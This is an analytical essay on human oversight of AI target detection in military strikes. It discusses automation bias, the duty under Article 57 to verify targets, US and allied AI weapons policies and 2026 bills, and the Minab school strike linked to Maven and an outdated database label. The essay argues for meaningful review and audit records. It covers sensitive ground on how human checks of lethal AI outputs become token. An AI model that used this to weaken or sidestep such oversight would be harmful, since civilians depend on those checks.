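General warnings do little to prevent over-reliance. Holbrook's robot told people that it could be wrong, and they followed it anyway. Kahn and colleagues recount in the 2024 paper that, in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, investigators found the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. If every detection carried a notice that AI can make mistakes, reviewers would soon stop noticing it. A message that appears only when it applies, such as "no tests of this model in snow", gives the reviewer a reason to act. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that some people will use it.

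Training is more promising, but there is little evidence for any particular course. Hawley thinks crews need to practice on difficult cases that teach them when the system fails. Before 2003, Patriot training consisted largely of routine drills that qualified people to join a crew. The Army has since added incidents like the two shootdowns to the training and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017, however, that the training was not much longer and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests when events departed from the script.

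An armed force could test its training using the aircraft experiment's design and its own images. It would randomly assign analysts to the course or a waiting list, then measure how often each group accepted wrong detections and rejected correct ones. This would remove the two main doubts about the cadet study, because both groups would start with similar skill and take the test in the same month.

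### Authority to stop a strike

A reviewer's judgement matters only if she can stop a strike. Hawley writes that officials claimed to meet the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" of Patriot even when that control meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the decision did no harm.

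Most targets that image detectors find allow more time for review than an incoming missile does. For buildings and parked vehicles, it is safer to require a reviewer's approval before any strike and to treat a missed deadline as a refusal. The screen should also show clearly what each command will do. The officer at battalion headquarters in 2003 had the authority to hold fire, but he gave an order that released a missile when he only wanted to get ready.

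Reviewers may also hesitate to use their authority if they expect to get in trouble for it. Commanders can look for this in records of how often reviewers reject a target, how long they take, and how often a superior overrules them. A low rejection rate may simply mean the detector is good. But if reviewers also approve planted errors, they need more time, better information or more support from their commanders.

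## What law and military policy require before acting

The law of war requires people who plan or order an attack to check that the target is military. It does not list the checks, set an acceptable error rate or mention machine learning. Military policies on AI cover building and testing software in more detail, but they give an operator little guidance on how much checking a single detection needs.

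### The duty to verify a target

The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military, and must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that a target is not. The article also requires constant care to spare civilians, so the duty continues after a commander approves a target.

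Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because of that last phrase, the age of the evidence matters legally. A building that was a barracks ten years ago qualifies only if its location, or its present or intended use, makes it military now.

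In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that a school, house or place of worship is not in military use, and to treat a person as a civilian. It sets no threshold for how much doubt triggers either rule. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops.

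A high confidence score can't settle this doubt, since it doesn't show who uses a building.

### States outside the Protocol

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, still binds them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes the duties in Article 57 as customary law.

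A July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This reversed the manual's earlier position that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status.

This change helps when a file is empty or ambiguous, but not when it is wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the Minab school as part of a naval base, so the available information did indicate a military objective, and only checking the label could have protected the school.

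The United States also holds that an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believes the target is lawful. Whether that belief is reasonable depends partly on what the attacker did to check it. According to Just Security's analysis, US targeting doctrine already requires officers to use current data and review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited database label.

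### When a better check takes longer

Britain's declaration defined "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander therefore doesn't have to run every check that exists. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that commanders need an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, but have some discretion over which resources to use.

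Suppose a detector marks a possible launcher that is likely to drive away in 40 minutes, and a radar aircraft can examine it in 15. In the earlier example, agreement from an independent radar raised the chance of a launcher from 18% to 64%. The check could change the decision and the delay would do little harm, so it is hard to call the check infeasible. If the radar needed three hours, the commander could reasonably say that waiting was not practicable.

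That would not make the strike lawful. A commander only has to do what is feasible to verify a target, but she still needs a reasonable belief that it is military. If the only evidence is a detection with an 18% chance of being right, she should keep watching the vehicle or let it go.

It is less clear whether commanders can rely on time pressure that they created themselves. Hitting 1,000 targets on the first day of a war may have military value, because the enemy has less time to hide or fire its weapons. The definition of feasibility includes military considerations, so a lawyer could argue that the plan's timetable is one of them. The argument is weak for fixed targets on long-standing lists, because planners could have rechecked those targets before the war.

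Better software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can compare ten years of images in a minute, a unit that has it can no longer say that the comparison takes too long. A system that speeds up targeting can therefore also add to the checks that the law requires of its users.

A state can be liable even for an honest mistake. In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held Eritrea liable for bombs that hit a school and its neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The commission accepted that the pilots had been aiming at the airport, but found that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions.

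### Whether the law demands an explainable system

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may have passed its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous output. The law requires attacks to be discriminating, and Boothby asks whether an attack can meet that requirement if nobody can explain how the system behind it reached its result. People make mistakes too, but others can usually find out why and learn from them. With an opaque system, that may take too long or be impossible.

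Opaque outputs are harder to check when systems are linked, because an officer may be unable to tell which system introduced an error. For example, a detector might mark trucks, a language model might describe them as a convoy, and a third program might rank the convoy as a target.

The best argument against requiring explanations starts from the text of the law, which regulates attacks and the precautions people take. Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target and does not mention how their tools work. Commanders have always used sources whose inner workings they could not inspect, such as informants and, in Wood's comparison, combat dogs. A rule requiring explanations could forbid an opaque detector whose boxes an analyst can easily check against the image, while allowing an interpretable one that makes more mistakes.

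The second view fits the treaty better. Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask how the operator uses the output. If a detection only prompts her to look, and other evidence then shows that the target is military, the detector's opacity matters no more than the motives behind an anonymous tip that proves correct. If the detection is the main reason for the strike, she needs test results from similar conditions to justify relying on it. Without them, she has neither an explanation of the output nor a record of the detector's accuracy, and it's hard to see how she has verified that the target is military.

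Boothby suggests treating trustworthiness as a matter of degree. States could set a minimum for each use, from very high for the use of force to absolute for nuclear weapons. Testers would measure systems against that minimum and check whether each system reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. The proposal's weakness is that there is no agreed scale, and research on calibration shows that measured reliability can change with weather conditions.

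Boothby also writes that commanders may assume that a system issued to them is lawful to use within the limits in its documents. This is fair to commanders, who can't test software themselves. But the assumption covers only the decision to use the system, so someone must still verify each target. It also no longer applies if a unit exceeds those limits, for example by using a detector in snow when its documents exclude snow.

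### What the policies require of an operator

The best-known American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It clearly applies to a missile that picks its own target, but generally not to a platform that recommends a target to a person who then orders a separate aircraft to strike, even though the recommendation may largely determine the result.

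Other policies cover more software but use more general language:

| Policy | What it covers | What it requires for the person checking an output |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | Appropriate levels of human judgement over force, and controls that trained operators readily understand |
| US AI principles (2020) | All Pentagon AI | Staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology, and auditable methods and data |
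| NATO AI principles (2021) | Allied defence uses of AI | Applications that are appropriately understandable and traceable |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | All British defence AI | Relevant people who understand both the system and its outputs, with design features to help them |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Military AI in general | Training in a system's limits, partly to reduce automation bias |
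| Draft text from the UN talks (2025) | Lethal autonomous weapons | Measures to reduce automation bias among operators |

JSP 936 comes closest to addressing the operator's problem because it mentions understanding outputs as well as systems. But none of the six sets a minimum review time, requires an independent source or defines how much understanding is "appropriate". A unit that gave its analysts a course and a manual could comply with most of them while allowing only 20 seconds to review each target.

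The United States launched the Political Declaration, a set of non-binding commitments that more than 50 states have endorsed. The UN talks, held under a treaty on conventional weapons, could lead to binding rules, but they concern autonomous weapons, so their language on automation bias would not apply to a recommendation platform unless states widened the scope.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

NATO restated its AI principles in 2024 and bought a version of Maven for its own command in 2025. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed new principles, according to Reuters, but the United States and China did not.

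American policy has changed the most. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, so operators should check whether the 2023 wording still applies.

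CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Depending on the wording, that could close the gap for platforms like Maven. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of rewriting the policy so quickly.

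Congress may write some of the rules into law. A scholar named Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without congressional approval. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the bills that senators introduced in May and June and the two chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill. Several provisions would affect people who check outputs:

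- The House draft would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force.
- The Senate draft would cover AI used in targeting and require training in how to question and override its outputs.
- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual outputs to a person for additional review.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow waivers for some autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than a trained operator's.

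Just Security points out that the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Congress usually passes the final defence bill in December or January, after negotiators from both chambers agree on one text.

A separate House bill contains the most concrete checking rule. For five years, it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule is a good idea but has a serious gap. In Minab, the outdated database entry was itself a non-AI source, so a commander could have followed the rule and still struck the school. The bill would be stronger if it also required the second source to be recent and independent of the data the AI used.

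### Legal assessments of the Minab strike

Lawyers who have assessed the strike publicly mostly agree that it broke the law of war, but they disagree about whether it could be a crime. *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that the failure to verify a fixed site the military could easily observe was hard to reconcile with Article 57. It treats this failure as a separate violation from hitting a civilian building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

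According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound, and the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. If anyone saw the result of the first strike in time, the duty to suspend the attack would have applied. If planners had programmed all three missiles in advance, investigators would need to ask why nobody planned a pause to reassess.

A war crime generally requires more than carelessness. According to Just Security's analysis, the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, criminalises intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects. If nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school, the strike falls well short of that standard. A charge of dereliction of duty under US military law is more realistic, according to the analysis, because prosecutors would have to prove only that a service member had a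 duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo accepts that a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but argues that gross failures to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo considers the failure in the Minab strike so obvious that it would be difficult to argue that the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk.

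The two assessments differ partly because they use different legal tests. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Bo's conclusion still seems too strong on the public evidence. Recklessness means recognising a serious risk and going ahead anyway, but an old label that nobody questioned suggests negligence.

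Both assessments predate reports that officials had been warned repeatedly to re-verify old intelligence. Those warnings strengthen the case that the strike violated Article 57, since they show that officials knew of the problem and had time to act. They are weaker evidence of a crime, because a commander would not have learned from a general warning about old files that this building was a school. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) called for an inquiry into whether those responsible should have known that children were there.

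Even if Maven recommended the site, people still had a duty to verify it. Bo adds that loading a targeting platform with outdated data, or failing to set it to flag old data, could itself violate the duty to take precautions. How far this applies depends on what the software could do in February, because Central Command reportedly added some of Maven's checks for inconsistent intelligence only after the strike.

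### Fewer civilian-harm specialists

In 2022, the Pentagon formalised a programme to reduce civilian harm, with about 200 staff, including some 30 at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on ProPublica's reporting, reports that the programme shrank until it existed mostly on paper. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and the command restored only a handful of positions during the Iran war. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Hegseth made the cuts.

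In one day, ten specialists working 12-hour shifts could have spent about seven minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and a single specialist could have spent 43 seconds on each.

Removing the civilian-harm specialists removed a fairly independent check on targeting. These specialists look for the schools and clinics in an area, while targeting staff look for evidence that a site is military, so they are less likely to repeat a mistake in a military database. Nobody can show that a full team would have caught the error in Minab.

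### Whether human approval is enough

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was apparently the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), which listed five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

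Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, so mistakes will follow. He also warned that one design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines most of the intelligence.

Admiral Cooper set out the Pentagon's position in March, saying that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. In May testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) described Maven as a set of tools that "amplify human judgment", built by engineers who had studied how military staff work. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators AI gives an advantage in targeting cycles, among other areas, and that the United States has to stay ahead.

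The Pentagon's argument has some force, because software that gathers scattered records in one place can leave a reviewer more time to think, and a slow search through many databases can also miss things. But Cooper's assurance doesn't answer the witnesses' objection, which was that a person can approve a target without being able to judge it, not that computers fire the missiles. The Pentagon could answer that objection by publishing how long reviewers spend on each target, how often they reject one and how often they approve planted errors. The speed figures it prefers to publish, such as 2,000 targets in 96 hours in a sworn statement that Just Security quotes, don't measure how good the reviews were.

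### Records that let investigators reconstruct a decision

Several of these disputes continue because outsiders do not know what people saw and did before a strike. A useful record would let an investigator reconstruct the decision as it looked at the time:

| What to keep | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The image, with its sensor and time | What the reviewer was able to see, and how old it was |
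| The model version and threshold | Which test results apply, and whether the model gives the same output again |
| The box, label, score and any warnings | What the software told the reviewer |
| The evidence viewed, with its original date | Whether the sources were current and independent |
| The time spent | Whether the reviewer could have made the necessary checks |
| The reviewer's name and first judgement | Who was responsible, and whether the machine changed her mind |
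| The reasons for the decision | Which facts she relied on to conclude that the target was military |

Software should save most of this automatically when the reviewer makes a decision. Databases change and contractors retrain models, so a link to the current version may lead to something the reviewer never saw. For a language model, the record needs to include the full question and answer, because the same question may produce a different answer later.

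Storage is not a serious obstacle. An uncompressed colour tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 3 megabytes, so saving tiles for 3,000 candidates would take less than 10 gigabytes a day.

Some log entries can easily be misread. For example, a target file may have been open for ten minutes because the reviewer was on the phone. An investigator can check a written reason such as "launch tube visible, no civilian buildings within 300 metres", but not the word "confirmed" chosen from a drop-down menu. Bo suggests blockchain-based audit trails, which make records harder to alter later but can't make a careless entry accurate.

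Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Just Security notes that such proposals give little guidance on which information to keep. The records should include rejected targets, because a commander who sees only approvals can't tell whether reviewers ever reject a target.

Records are also useful only if somebody compares them with what happened. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". For Minab, a log of the order in which staff opened the database entry, the satellite picture and Maven's recommendation would help show how much they relied on the software.
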